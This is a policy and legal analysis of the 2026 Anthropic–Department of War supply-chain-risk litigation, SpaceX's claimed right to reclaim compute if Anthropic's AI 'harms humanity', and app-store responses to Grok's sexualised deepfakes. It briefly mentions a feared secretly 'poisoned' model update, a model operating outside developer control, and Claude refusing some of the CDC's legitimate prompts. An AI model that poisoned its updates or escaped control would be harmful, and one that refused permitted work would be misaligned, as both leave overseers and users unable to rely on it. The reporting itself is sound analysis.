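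The department could not easily make an exception because, on 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every department contract for AI services.

Two incidents added to the department's distrust of Anthropic. Michael said in a court declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but to a military officer this would sound like having to ask a contractor for permission in the middle of an operation. In the other incident, an Anthropic executive, speaking to a software vendor, questioned Claude's use in an overseas operation. Media reports identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, according to RedState's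 *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Lin's order notes that nobody has established what the executive was worried about, that the government identified no attempt to stop the use, and that Amodei later told the department that Anthropic had no objection to it.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the department had many other vendors, which had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop the department, its partners and other agencies from working with it. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.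 The two threats were hard to reconcile, because designating Anthropic a supply chain risk implied that Claude was too dangerous to use, while invoking the Act implied that the department needed it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

### The directive and the boycott

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company.

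The last part, which Lin calls a secondary boycott, threatened Anthropic more than the loss of the contract did. Anthropic rents its computing power from other companies, and the biggest cloud providers also sell to the military. Taken literally, Hegseth's post would have made Amazon, Google and Microsoft choose between Anthropic and the military. They kept selling Claude to customers outside defence work, and the government later conceded in court that no statute allowed Hegseth to order the boycott. Microsoft also publicly opposed the department's demands, according to The National (2026).

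Civilian agencies obeyed Trump within days, and several within hours. The General Services Administration, which runs a shared AI service for the government, suspended Claude the same Friday, and the government's personnel office blocked it. The Treasury followed on Monday. The agency in charge of nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the department hours after the department said it would cut ties with Anthropic. In an internal memo that the news site The Information later published, Amodei called the safety layer in that deal "safety theater". Having a willing rival to turn to made Hegseth's threat much easier to carry out. However, a group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, and four technology trade associations filed another, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's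 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Two statutes, two designations

Hegseth signed the formal papers on 3 March. He relied on two laws that define a supply chain risk differently, which is largely why the courts disagreed.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 measure on defence purchasing | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
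| Who might do the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" | sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Set aside, 27 August 2026 | Upheld, 25 September 2026 |

Both laws let the Secretary exclude a supplier without the usual procedure for barring a contractor. Just Security, a website on national security law, found no public record of an earlier designation under section 3252.

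The case against Anthropic rested on a four-page memo by Michael, dated 2 March, the first working day after the posts. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He wrote that this risk had grown during the negotiations, as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, claimed a role in approving operations, and then became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

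Anthropic saw little of this at the time. It received notice of the section 4713 designation on 4 March but did not receive the determination itself until 19 March, according to its brief (Anthropic, 2026). On the morning of 4 March, Michael was still negotiating and emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March.

### The California ruling

On 26 March, Lin provisionally blocked Trump's directive, Hegseth's boycott and the section 3252 designation, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that section 3252 covers covert acts by hostile parties. A company's open refusal to sell its product for certain uses, even a stubborn refusal, is not such an act.

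By then the department had also stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. Its technical case now rested on the risk that the company might deliver a secretly "poisoned" new version. Lin answered that many software suppliers could do the same, and that the department tests each Claude model and decides when to install it. Anthropic differed from those suppliers only in that the department distrusted it, and the reasons the department gave were largely Anthropic's questions and public criticism.

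She also found serious procedural failings. The Secretary must determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available and explain to Congress which ones he considered. In his notices to the committees, Hegseth stated that none was available but did not discuss any alternatives. Department regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while also negotiating the contract.

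Lin's finding of retaliation has consequences for other suppliers. The First Amendment forbids the government to punish protected speech, so she asked whether Anthropic's public statements were a substantial motive for the measures and, if so, whether the government would have acted the same way without those statements. She relied on the wording of the posts, in which Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance", on Michael's complaints about the press, and on the fact that the measures came one day after Amodei's public refusal. Anthropic had held security clearances and received praise for two years with the same two limits in place.

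This is good evidence that the publicity influenced how harsh and how broad the measures were. It is less clear that Anthropic would have avoided designation by refusing privately. Hegseth first threatened designation in a closed meeting, two days before Amodei's statement, and made it depend on the contract term. Lin replied that press coverage had begun weeks before that meeting. She also pointed to a filing in which the government said the department feared secret changes to Claude whatever the department's contractual rights were. She took this as an admission that Anthropic could not have avoided designation by signing on 27 February.

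Lin's ruling left the department free to choose another AI supplier. She also rejected the claim that Trump's directive violated the separation of powers.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The judges in Washington were more sympathetic to the department. On 8 April they refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while they considered the case, citing the active military conflict. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, upheld the designation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

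Katsas gave "manipulate" a neutral dictionary meaning, roughly to arrange, operate or control. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates how its product works by deliberately training Claude to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motives. Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". But he held that the department could reasonably see a danger, because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", and a defence system that relied on Claude might therefore "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

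Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot access or change a deployed model does not answer this argument, because the company trains refusals into the model before delivering it. The majority said that such restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The only such incident in the California record involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model in 2025. Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The incident shows that trained refusals can obstruct government users, but it is weak evidence about Claude Gov.

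The majority also accepted Hegseth's view that no milder measure would be enough. According to National Law Review, the judges accepted his choice of a "clean break" over a slow and costly review of every system that used Claude. They doubted that the label had done Anthropic special harm, since the company's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion after the exclusion. The department had skipped the advance notice that section 4713 normally requires, but the majority treated this as harmless error, according to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' notes to clients.

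On the retaliation claim, Katsas found no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion. The department had tolerated years of that advocacy and kept negotiating after the company published articles calling for limits on AI. He concluded that the department excluded Anthropic because the company had refused a contract term.

Henderson would have read the list of harms in section 4713 as a whole. A general phrase at the end of a list normally takes its meaning from the items before it, so "otherwise manipulate", coming after sabotage and malicious functions, should cover only subversive or deceptive conduct. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe the threats it had in mind. The text partly supports the majority, because the list also includes extracting data,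 which a supplier could do openly and without malice. Henderson's objection to the ruling's consequences is harder to answer. She wrote that under the ruling a contractor must "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

Katsas wrote that the two rulings could coexist because section 3252 requires an adversary and section 4713 does not. That difference reconciles the rulings on the definitions but not on the finding of retaliation, where the two courts looked at essentially the same events and disagreed about why the department acted.

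The majority's reading also applies well beyond AI. National Law Review points out that a company selling software by subscription can cut off a customer who doesn't pay, and could therefore "deny" the government access. If so, the power to withhold service is itself a supply chain risk, and the Secretary may exclude any supplier that has it. Under this ruling, the federal government can treat a provider's leverage as a legal ground for punishing it, which most customers could never do.

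### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues the panel gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also argues the panel excused the missing notice, departed from the circuit's precedents on due process and ignored direct evidence of retaliation.

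The government opposed Anthropic's request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek 2026, Law360). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. But *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case* (Lotshaw 2026) reports that around the beginning of December the full court declined to revisit a panel ruling that let the administration expand fast-track deportations. The court had not announced a decision on Anthropic's request by early December.

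For now, only the narrower exclusion applies. Lin's injunction still blocks the section 3252 designation and the related agency bans. Under section 4713, the department can bar contractors from using Claude to perform its contracts, but contractors have to act only once a contracting officer applies the ban in writing. Mondaq interprets this as allowing them to keep Claude for unrelated commercial work. Separating the two kinds of work is hard when they share staff and software, so National Law Review expects some contractors to drop Anthropic altogether. That would give the ban some of the effect of the boycott that Hegseth had no power to order.

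### Who decides on lawful missions

The department argues that a military cannot let a supplier decide which lawful missions it may carry out. Commanders must know in advance what their systems will do, and if a model refuses a task during an operation, the supplier's good intentions do not help the people who were relying on it. Congress, the courts and elected leaders decide what is lawful and answer for it in ways that Anthropic's managers do not. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier that takes on critical work and reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

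Ending Anthropic's own contract also would not have removed Claude from other contractors' products. Lin thought ordinary rules could deal with this, since they forbid most subcontracts above $45,000 with a company the government has barred. But those rules exempt off-the-shelf commercial products, which might well include Claude, so the department's concern about subcontractors is reasonable.

Anthropic argues that a supplier may decline to sell a particular use of its product and should not be punished for declining. It disclosed both limits in advance, and the department accepted them for about a year before asking for broader use. Anthropic never claimed the power to stop a mission, because the department could carry out any mission with another company's model, and Anthropic offered to help it switch. If a supplier can be given a label meant for saboteurs after openly stating its limits,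 others will keep quiet about what their products can't safely do. The trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

These positions conflict less than they appear to in the posts of 27 February, since both allow the department to stop buying Claude. The need for reliable systems is a good reason to remove Claude from weapons and command systems, including those that contractors build, but not to forbid a housing regulator to use it or to stop an aircraft maker from using it for its accounts. Anthropic has a much stronger case against those last two restrictions. It is less clear whether the department needed a national security designation to remove Claude from its own supply chain. An ordinary rule that defence software must not refuse lawful orders would have met the operational need without labelling any company a security risk, though it would probably have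 taken longer to apply.

### How fast the department replaced Claude

The department could not stop using Claude immediately. Hegseth announced that Anthropic would continue to serve the department for up to six months, and on 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove the company's products. Mondaq puts the final deadline at 30 September. The war with Iran began the day after Trump's directive, and the military used Claude to support its operations there, according to CNBC reporting cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

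On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the department was not using Claude for war activities or in its supply chain. If that is accurate, the department replaced Claude in its most sensitive work in less than nine months. He also said that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. This does not match the court record, which shows that Anthropic had offered to drop every limit except the two. RedState's account of the D.C. ruling lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic permitted.

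The government did not give up Anthropic's technology entirely. In April the company announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and fixing weaknesses in software, and senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. According to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War, began deploying Mythos at around the same time. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment". Officials were apparently willing to work with a company they had labelled a security risk when it had something they could not easily get elsewhere. The department needed months to replace the older Claude models, but that dependence did not lead it to accept the two limits on their use.

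Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Over a hundred business customers had contacted the company, worried about being associated with it, and one partner had switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic still went public on 19 November at a value of almost $2 trillion. Investors were valuing a company that had lost its defence work but faced neither a government-wide ban nor a boycott by every military contractor, because Lin had blocked both within a month.

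## SpaceX's stated right to take computing power back from Anthropic

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, had agreed to rent Anthropic a huge amount of computing power. In May 2026, Musk wrote that SpaceX could take it back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". He was claiming the power to judge a competitor, because SpaceX has its own model, Grok, which competes with Claude. Anthropic was the customer in this case, whereas in its dispute with the Department of War it was the supplier setting limits.

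### A post on X

The two companies announced the deal on 6 May. Anthropic would get more than 300 megawatts of capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, on undisclosed terms, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026). Anthropic badly needed the computing power. Amodei said the company had planned for tenfold growth, but revenue and usage were growing at a rate of 80 times a year, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*. SpaceX had spare capacity because it had bought Musk's AI company, xAI, in February, and Grok did not use all the capacity of xAI's data centres. Colossus reportedly ran at less than half its capacity in 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*.

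Musk had been hostile to Anthropic until then. In February he told the company that its AI hated "Whites & Asians, especially Chinese, heterosexuals and men" and called this "misanthropic and evil", as IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* recounts. In May he wrote on X that he had spent time with senior Anthropic staff and come away impressed. He added that SpaceX would provide computing power to AI companies that were "taking the right steps to ensure it is good for humanity", and that it reserved the right to reclaim the computing power if their AI harmed humanity. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, reproduced the posts. As worded, the policy covers any AI company that rents from SpaceX, including Google since June.

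Some news outlets treated the condition in the post as a term of the contract. NDTV wrote that the contract "allegedly" included a "Humanity Clause". But the companies had not mentioned the condition in their press release, and *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) and Euronews (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the contract included the condition.

The securities filings do not support the idea that the agreements contain a condition about harm. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which revised its prospectus for investors, summarises the fee, the number of chips, the notice period and Anthropic's ownership of its models and data. It gives one reason why SpaceX might want the capacity back: "reallocation of that capacity for our own internal initiatives". The summary includes no condition about harm, and press accounts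 of the terms in Anthropic's own prospectus, filed in October, do not mention one either.

SpaceX did not file the agreements, and its summary of them may leave out some terms. On 28 May Musk posted that the deal was a 180-day lease, which the prospectus did not mention at the time. SpaceX added that detail later, according to Campbell in *Elon Musk's Very Loud IPO Quiet Period*. So Musk's posts can include real terms before the filings do. But when SpaceX revised the passage four weeks after the "harm humanity" post, it did not add that condition.

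Musk's later remarks make a separate clause look even less likely. At a conference on 18 November, he described the agreements as short-term deals that either side could end. He said he would "obviously" end them if he felt that Anthropic was doing something "really terrible for the world", according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Names 2 Anthropic Favorites Ahead Of Its IPO*. He seemed to be describing how he would use an ordinary right to terminate.

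### The terms on file

That right to leave has changed twice since May, and the price has more than doubled.

| | SpaceX's first public prospectus, 20 May | SpaceX's amendment, 3 June | Anthropic's prospectus, 26 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full capacity | $1.25 billion | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion |
| End of term | May 2029 | May 2029 | 2029 |
| Most Anthropic could pay | about $45 billion | about $45 billion | $120.5 billion |
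| Earliest notice by either side | no waiting period | after three months | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for another |
| Length of notice | 90 days | 90 days | 90 days |

Willison (2026) preserved the May wording, and *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the June and October terms. Under the June terms, either side could have given notice from about August. Both companies gave up that option for several more months in return for a much larger contract.

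The October prospectus gives only the months in which the fixed periods end. If either side gives notice as soon as it can, the first agreement will end between the start of April and the start of May 2027, and the second between the end of May and the end of June. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) found no report of a cancellation notice by mid-November.

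### Leaving without giving a reason

Once the fixed periods are over, SpaceX can end the agreements without accusing Anthropic of anything, so a moral clause would add very little to its power. SpaceX does not have to define harm or prove that any occurred, and no judge would have to decide whether Claude is bad for humanity.

Outsiders would also find it nearly impossible to tell whether SpaceX was following its stated standard. If SpaceX gave notice in January and Musk posted that Claude had become dangerous, he might mean it, or SpaceX might want the chips for Grok, or another customer might have offered more. The notice would be valid in each case. SpaceX could also punish Anthropic for something Claude said and describe the decision as routine. Outsiders could look at the timing and who got the machines next, but they would have no finding to examine. Microsoft at least had to tell Israel's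 defence ministry which of its terms it was enforcing.

Musk has already given a commercial reason for wanting to be able to end the deal easily. In May he wrote that the deal's short term was "our request, not Anthropic's", promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp" and warned that SpaceX "might need it back" if computing power became very scarce. The Next Web reported these posts in *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*.

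A harm clause could still matter during the fixed period. If Claude did something terrible in December 2026, SpaceX could not yet give ordinary notice and, without another contractual ground, would have to keep the machines running until at least April. A clause could also matter in a later emergency, because 90 days is far too long to wait if an AI system is doing serious damage. Agreements of this kind usually let a provider suspend service for a serious breach, and these may well do so, but neither company has publicly described such a term.

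The clause would matter even more in Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Infobae reports that those contracts mostly can't be cancelled except for serious breaches that go uncorrected. To cancel over a breach of its standard, a supplier would therefore need to have written that standard into the contract.

### What each side would lose

Anthropic has quickly become SpaceX's largest customer. SpaceX's quarterly reports refer to an unnamed "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, citing a person familiar with the matter. Customer B provided 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*, and 34.5% in the third. The next-largest customer provided 16.6%, and Infobae's *Anthropic ya es el mayor cliente de SpaceX* (2026) suggests this may be all US government agencies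 combined.

Cape Fear Advisors put SpaceX's third-quarter revenue at $14.6 billion, so Anthropic's share comes to about $5 billion, or $1.7 billion a month. That $5 billion is about two thirds of the $7.56 billion that Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* gives for SpaceX's AI division.

Anthropic's share of SpaceX's revenue should rise again. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay $9.3 billion a quarter, or about 49% of the total if SpaceX's other revenue stayed at its third-quarter level. Google's full fee of $920 million a month, which began in October, would lower that share to about 43%.

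In May the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees American share offerings, asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing its agreements with Anthropic. A company normally has to file a contract on which its business is "substantially dependent". SpaceX replied that the agreements did not qualify, because either side could leave on 90 days' notice and the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers", as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors.

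That was a reasonable answer while computing power was scarce, and Google's fee supports it to some extent. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips. That is roughly $8,400 per chip, compared with about $3,800 under Anthropic's June terms. Google may be getting newer chips, so the comparison is loose, but another large buyer was clearly willing to pay. Anthropic's contract has since grown to $3.1 billion a month, and it would be harder to find a new tenant for a contract that size. SpaceX could use the machines for Grok instead, but it would lose the rent. A Morningstar analyst told The New York Times that renting out capacity brings in substantially more than Grok does, according to IBTimes UK.

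Anthropic's dependence on SpaceX is harder to measure. Nobody seems to have published SpaceX's share of Anthropic's total capacity in chips or megawatts, so the best available proxy is spending. The $120.5 billion is about 13% of the roughly $900.9 billion in commitments that Anthropic disclosed in November, nearly all of them for computing and infrastructure. That share understates SpaceX's current importance, because much of the rest pays for capacity that Anthropic will receive over many years. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter, or about $1.9 billion a month, and its monthly bill from SpaceX alone will soon be well above that.

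If SpaceX gave notice, Anthropic would keep its models and data but would have 90 days to replace hundreds of thousands of chips. It would probably have to ration Claude again. Anthropic raised usage limits for users of its coding tool and some other customers as soon as it got access to Colossus 1, and it would have to reverse such increases if it could not find other machines. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that failing to secure enough computing power is a significant risk.

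A shortage of chips therefore favours SpaceX, which could find another customer while Anthropic struggled to find another supplier. In a glut, Anthropic could move easily and SpaceX would be left with idle data centres. SpaceX is building many more of them. It had 1.7 gigawatts of capacity at the end of September, and Musk said he would be surprised if it brought less than 13 gigawatts online by the end of 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*.

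Anthropic is also preparing alternatives. In July it announced a deal with the chip maker AMD for up to two gigawatts, with the first gigawatt due in the first half of 2027. The full two gigawatts would be over three times the capacity of Colossus 1, and deliveries should begin around the time when Anthropic or SpaceX could first end their agreement. If delivery is on schedule, SpaceX's leverage may be shrinking by the time SpaceX can use it.

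The two companies' plans are uncertain. An unconfirmed summary of an Anthropic meeting with analysts circulated on X in November and suggested that the SpaceX deal would not last beyond mid-2027. A week later, Musk said Anthropic had told him it would most likely want another 10 gigawatts. Anthropic has announced no such order, and each side has an interest in appearing to have other options.

### "Harm humanity" as a standard

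Musk did not define harm to humanity, and Willison presumed that Musk would decide what counted. Musk said much the same in November, when his test was whether he felt that Anthropic was doing something terrible. Nobody inside SpaceX is in a strong position to overrule him, because the company expected him to hold about 82.4% of shareholder votes and control the election of the board after its June flotation.

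The wording is so vague that it could refer to a model that escapes human control or to a criminal who uses Claude to write malicious software. Some people would apply it to Claude's part in the war with Iran, while others would say that Anthropic endangers people by refusing military work. Musk complained in February about bias in Claude's answers, which falls far short of what most people would call harming humanity.

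Musk's judgement of Anthropic also changed completely within three months. The known reason is that he met its staff and, he said, no one set off his "evil detector". He has not pointed to any change in Claude. Gene Munster, an investor who gave the deal an 80% chance of lasting two years, told Fortune that the provision mattered less than "who's running the provision".

SpaceX has not said who would establish the facts. Like other cloud providers, it would need outside evidence to know what Claude is doing for its users. Musk has not offered Anthropic a hearing or an appeal either. Anthropic could sue if SpaceX broke the contract, but a court would have nothing to review if SpaceX gave its 90 days' notice.

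SpaceX's interest in Grok makes these problems worse. The New York Times reported that the head of SpaceX's AI division told employees in November that the company was falling behind Anthropic. Taking the machines back would slow a competitor and free chips for SpaceX's own model, and a finding of harm would give SpaceX a respectable reason to do so. Musk has not announced a comparable test for Grok, which, according to Euronews, generated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days in early 2026.

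Musk denies that he would use the contract this way. In July, when a user on X suggested that he could cripple Anthropic by cutting off its computing power, he replied "That's not my style", according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Says He Was Wrong About Anthropic, Calls It AI Leader*. SpaceX has expanded the deal several times, which so far fits his denial. But the rent also creates a conflict of interest, because a company that gets over a third of its revenue from one customer has a strong reason to overlook harm. At present, that seems more likely than SpaceX cutting Anthropic off to cripple it.

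### The case for a harm clause

There is still a good argument for giving a computing supplier a right like this, since few others could physically stop an advanced AI system. Andrew Moore, a former head of Google's cloud AI business, told Fortune that whoever controls the data centre "really does control the application of artificial intelligence right now". If a model were causing serious harm and its developer would not stop it, most people would want the supplier to be able to act before a regulator had finished its inquiry.

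Anthropic also can't easily object in principle, since it claims the right to refuse to supply its own product for uses it considers dangerous. Musk's meetings with Anthropic's staff were a crude form of vetting, but many landlords would not have vetted the company at all. As a competitor, SpaceX also understands the technology well enough to recognise a problem that an ordinary property company would miss.

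All of this supports a written clause much more than a post on X. The contract could list the events that would let SpaceX take computing power back, such as a model operating outside its developer's control, and require an outside expert to confirm them. In an emergency, SpaceX could suspend service at once and restore it when Anthropic had fixed the problem. For the clause to restrain SpaceX as well as Anthropic, SpaceX would also have to give up its right to end the contract without a reason, or at least promise not to use the reclaimed machines for Grok. It would then lose the flexibility that Musk says he asked for.

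Even a well-written clause would give SpaceX limited power to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic also runs on machines from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so if SpaceX objected to one model, Anthropic could move it to another cloud and make up for the lost computing power by rationing its harmless services. To stop the model, SpaceX would need the other suppliers to refuse to run it too.

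## App stores: the calls to remove Grok and the removal of ICEBlock

In January 2026, Apple privately threatened to remove Elon Musk's Grok app from the App Store because people were using it to make sexual images of real women without their consent. Apple never carried out the threat, and Grok is still in both main app stores. In October 2025, Apple had removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, on the day the US attorney general demanded it.

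### What the stores check

Apple reviews every app before releasing it on the App Store, and developers must give the reviewers a working login and describe each new feature. The reviewers have a lot of discretion. In its *App Review Guidelines*, as of April 2026, Apple says it will reject anything it believes is "over the line", and it defines the line by quoting a Supreme Court justice, "I'll know it when I see it".

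Apple's rules covered sexual images made without consent, but did not mention them explicitly until October 2026. Rule 1.1 forbids content that is offensive or "just plain creepy", and rule 1.1.4 forbids overtly sexual material. Rule 1.2 requires apps that carry users' content to be able to filter it, take reports about it and block abusive users. Apple may remove an app without notice if people end up using it mainly for pornography or for "objectification of real people".

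Google's rules were more specific. Its *Inappropriate Content* policy forbids "apps that claim to undress people", even as a joke. It also forbids sexual content made without consent through deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of real people. Google banned undressing apps after a wave of crude ones in 2020 and 2021, and added the mention of deepfakes in 2023. *Apps like Grok are explicitly banned under Google's rules*, aggregoctt's copy of an Ars Technica article, gives this history and argues that the wording plainly applies to Grok.

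Reviewing an app before it goes on sale works badly for AI. An app's image generator usually runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can change what it produces after the store has approved the app. Google has partly adapted by testing such apps repeatedly for as long as they are on sale, according to *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Aquino 2026). Developers must also open their paid features to reviewers, who could otherwise miss a forbidden function.

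### What a removed developer loses

If Apple closes a developer's account as well as removing the app, the developer's other apps are removed too. The developer can still reach iPhone owners through other app marketplaces, but Apple allows these mainly in the European Union and Japan. Apple checks the apps in those marketplaces against a shorter list of rules. The April version of that list left out the rules on creepy and overtly sexual content, so a European developer could in principle offer a refused app through another marketplace.

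Elsewhere, the developer is left with the web, which Apple recommends to anyone who dislikes its rules. Removal would have affected Grok less than most apps, because it has a website and is built into the social network X. ICEBlock was an iPhone app with far fewer other ways to reach users.

### The images and the senators' letter

X has a Grok bot that replies publicly to users' posts. In early January it was posting sexualised pictures of real people, mostly women but also some children, at users' request. Many showed the person in skimpy or transparent underwear. Three US senators said some showed women being abused or killed. The OECD's *Apple Threatens Removal of Grok AI App Over Sexualized Deepfake Scandal* (2026) refers to millions of sexualised images, broadly in line with the Euronews estimate, and credits the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, with documenting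 the incident. "Sexualised" is a broad term, and not all of these images would have been illegal.

On 9 January the Democratic senators Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok until X had fixed the problem. They quoted the stores' rules and pointed out that both companies defend their control over app distribution, in court and in public, by saying that it keeps users safe. They argued that inaction would undermine this defence. MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026) reproduces much of the letter.

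A coalition of 28 advocacy groups made the same demand, according to donohoe's news digest *Apple App Store threatened to remove Grok over deepfakes*. In June, protesters repeated the demand outside Apple's offices during its developer conference.

By the time the senators wrote, X had limited image generation to paying subscribers and restricted what the reply bot would produce. But NBC News found that the standalone Grok app, the Grok website and the Grok tab within X could still make the images. PhoneArena's *The disturbing reason why lawmakers want Apple, Google to remove X* quotes Wyden as saying that X was merely making some users "pay for the privilege of producing horrific images".

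Regulators in Europe and Britain were taking steps towards investigations at the time, according to CyberScoop. Later, in March, the European Parliament approved a ban on "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, with exceptions for invented characters and people who consent. Cybernews' *Apple tightens App Store rules to keep AI nudification apps out* also describes a British proposal that would give companies 48 hours to take down intimate images shared without consent.

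### What Apple did in private

Apple said nothing in public about Grok that winter. Its version of events became known only in April, when NBC News obtained its reply to the senators. After complaints and news coverage in January, Apple had found both X and Grok in breach of its guidelines and told their developers to submit plans for better moderation. Musk's AI company, xAI, submitted a Grok update, which Apple rejected as inadequate. The developers then submitted new versions of both apps. Apple decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but Grok had not, so it rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app. Apple approved Grok after further changes.

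This is fairly good evidence that Apple had leverage, since xAI kept revising the app until Apple accepted it. But regulators, senators and the press were also putting pressure on xAI, and nobody can say how much Apple's threat contributed. The changes were only partly effective. PhoneArena's *Apple secretly threatened to ban Grok from the App Store* cites a report from April that found dozens of new cases within a month, although the volume had fallen since January.

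Apple also chose mild pressure. Rejecting an update leaves the existing version in the App Store, so people could still download Grok while Apple considered it in breach of its rules. Because the talks were secret, parents did not know what Apple had concluded about the app, and other developers could not learn how much moderation Apple required.

Apple may have had a legal reason to be careful about removing Grok. Musk's companies had sued it in 2025, accusing it of suppressing apps such as Grok in the App Store, and removing the app would have given them a new complaint. The companies moved to drop the suit in September 2026 (Bonk, 2026, *Elon Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI just moved to dismiss their lawsuit*).

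Much less is known about Google's dealings with xAI. Google kept both apps in its store even though its written rules covered the case more directly than Apple's did.

### Smaller apps under the same rules

Grok's defenders could fairly say that the stores carried many other apps that did the same thing. *TTP Report* (2026), published on 27 January by the Tech Transparency Project, the research arm of the watchdog Campaign for Accountability, identified 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in the App Store that could easily make sexualised images of women without their consent. According to Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps*, the apps had more than 700 million downloads and had brought in over $117 million. The App Store listed some of them as suitable for four-year-olds.

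In April, Campaign for Accountability's second *TTP Report* (2026) found that the stores' own search suggestions and advertisements led people to such apps. Apple then removed 15 apps and contacted the developers of six others, according to Shopifreaks' *Apple and Google promoted nudify deepfake apps* (2026). Google replied that it does not allow apps with sexual content and was still investigating.

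In July, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, told Apple to remove eight apps and Google to remove five. He accused both companies of "aiding and abetting" the sale of illegal pornography and gave them 28 days to explain how they would comply. The city could seek penalties of at least $25,000 per violation. Google removed all five. Apple removed three, began closing their developers' accounts and told four other developers to fix their violations or face removal, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting*.

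Apple has also given second chances to less famous developers, including six in April and four in July. Many of the small apps had been on sale for some time with no known sanction before outsiders handed over their lists. The written rules also support treating Grok somewhat differently from an app built to undress people, because most of what Grok does is harmless and its offence under rule 1.2 was a poor filter, which a developer can fix.

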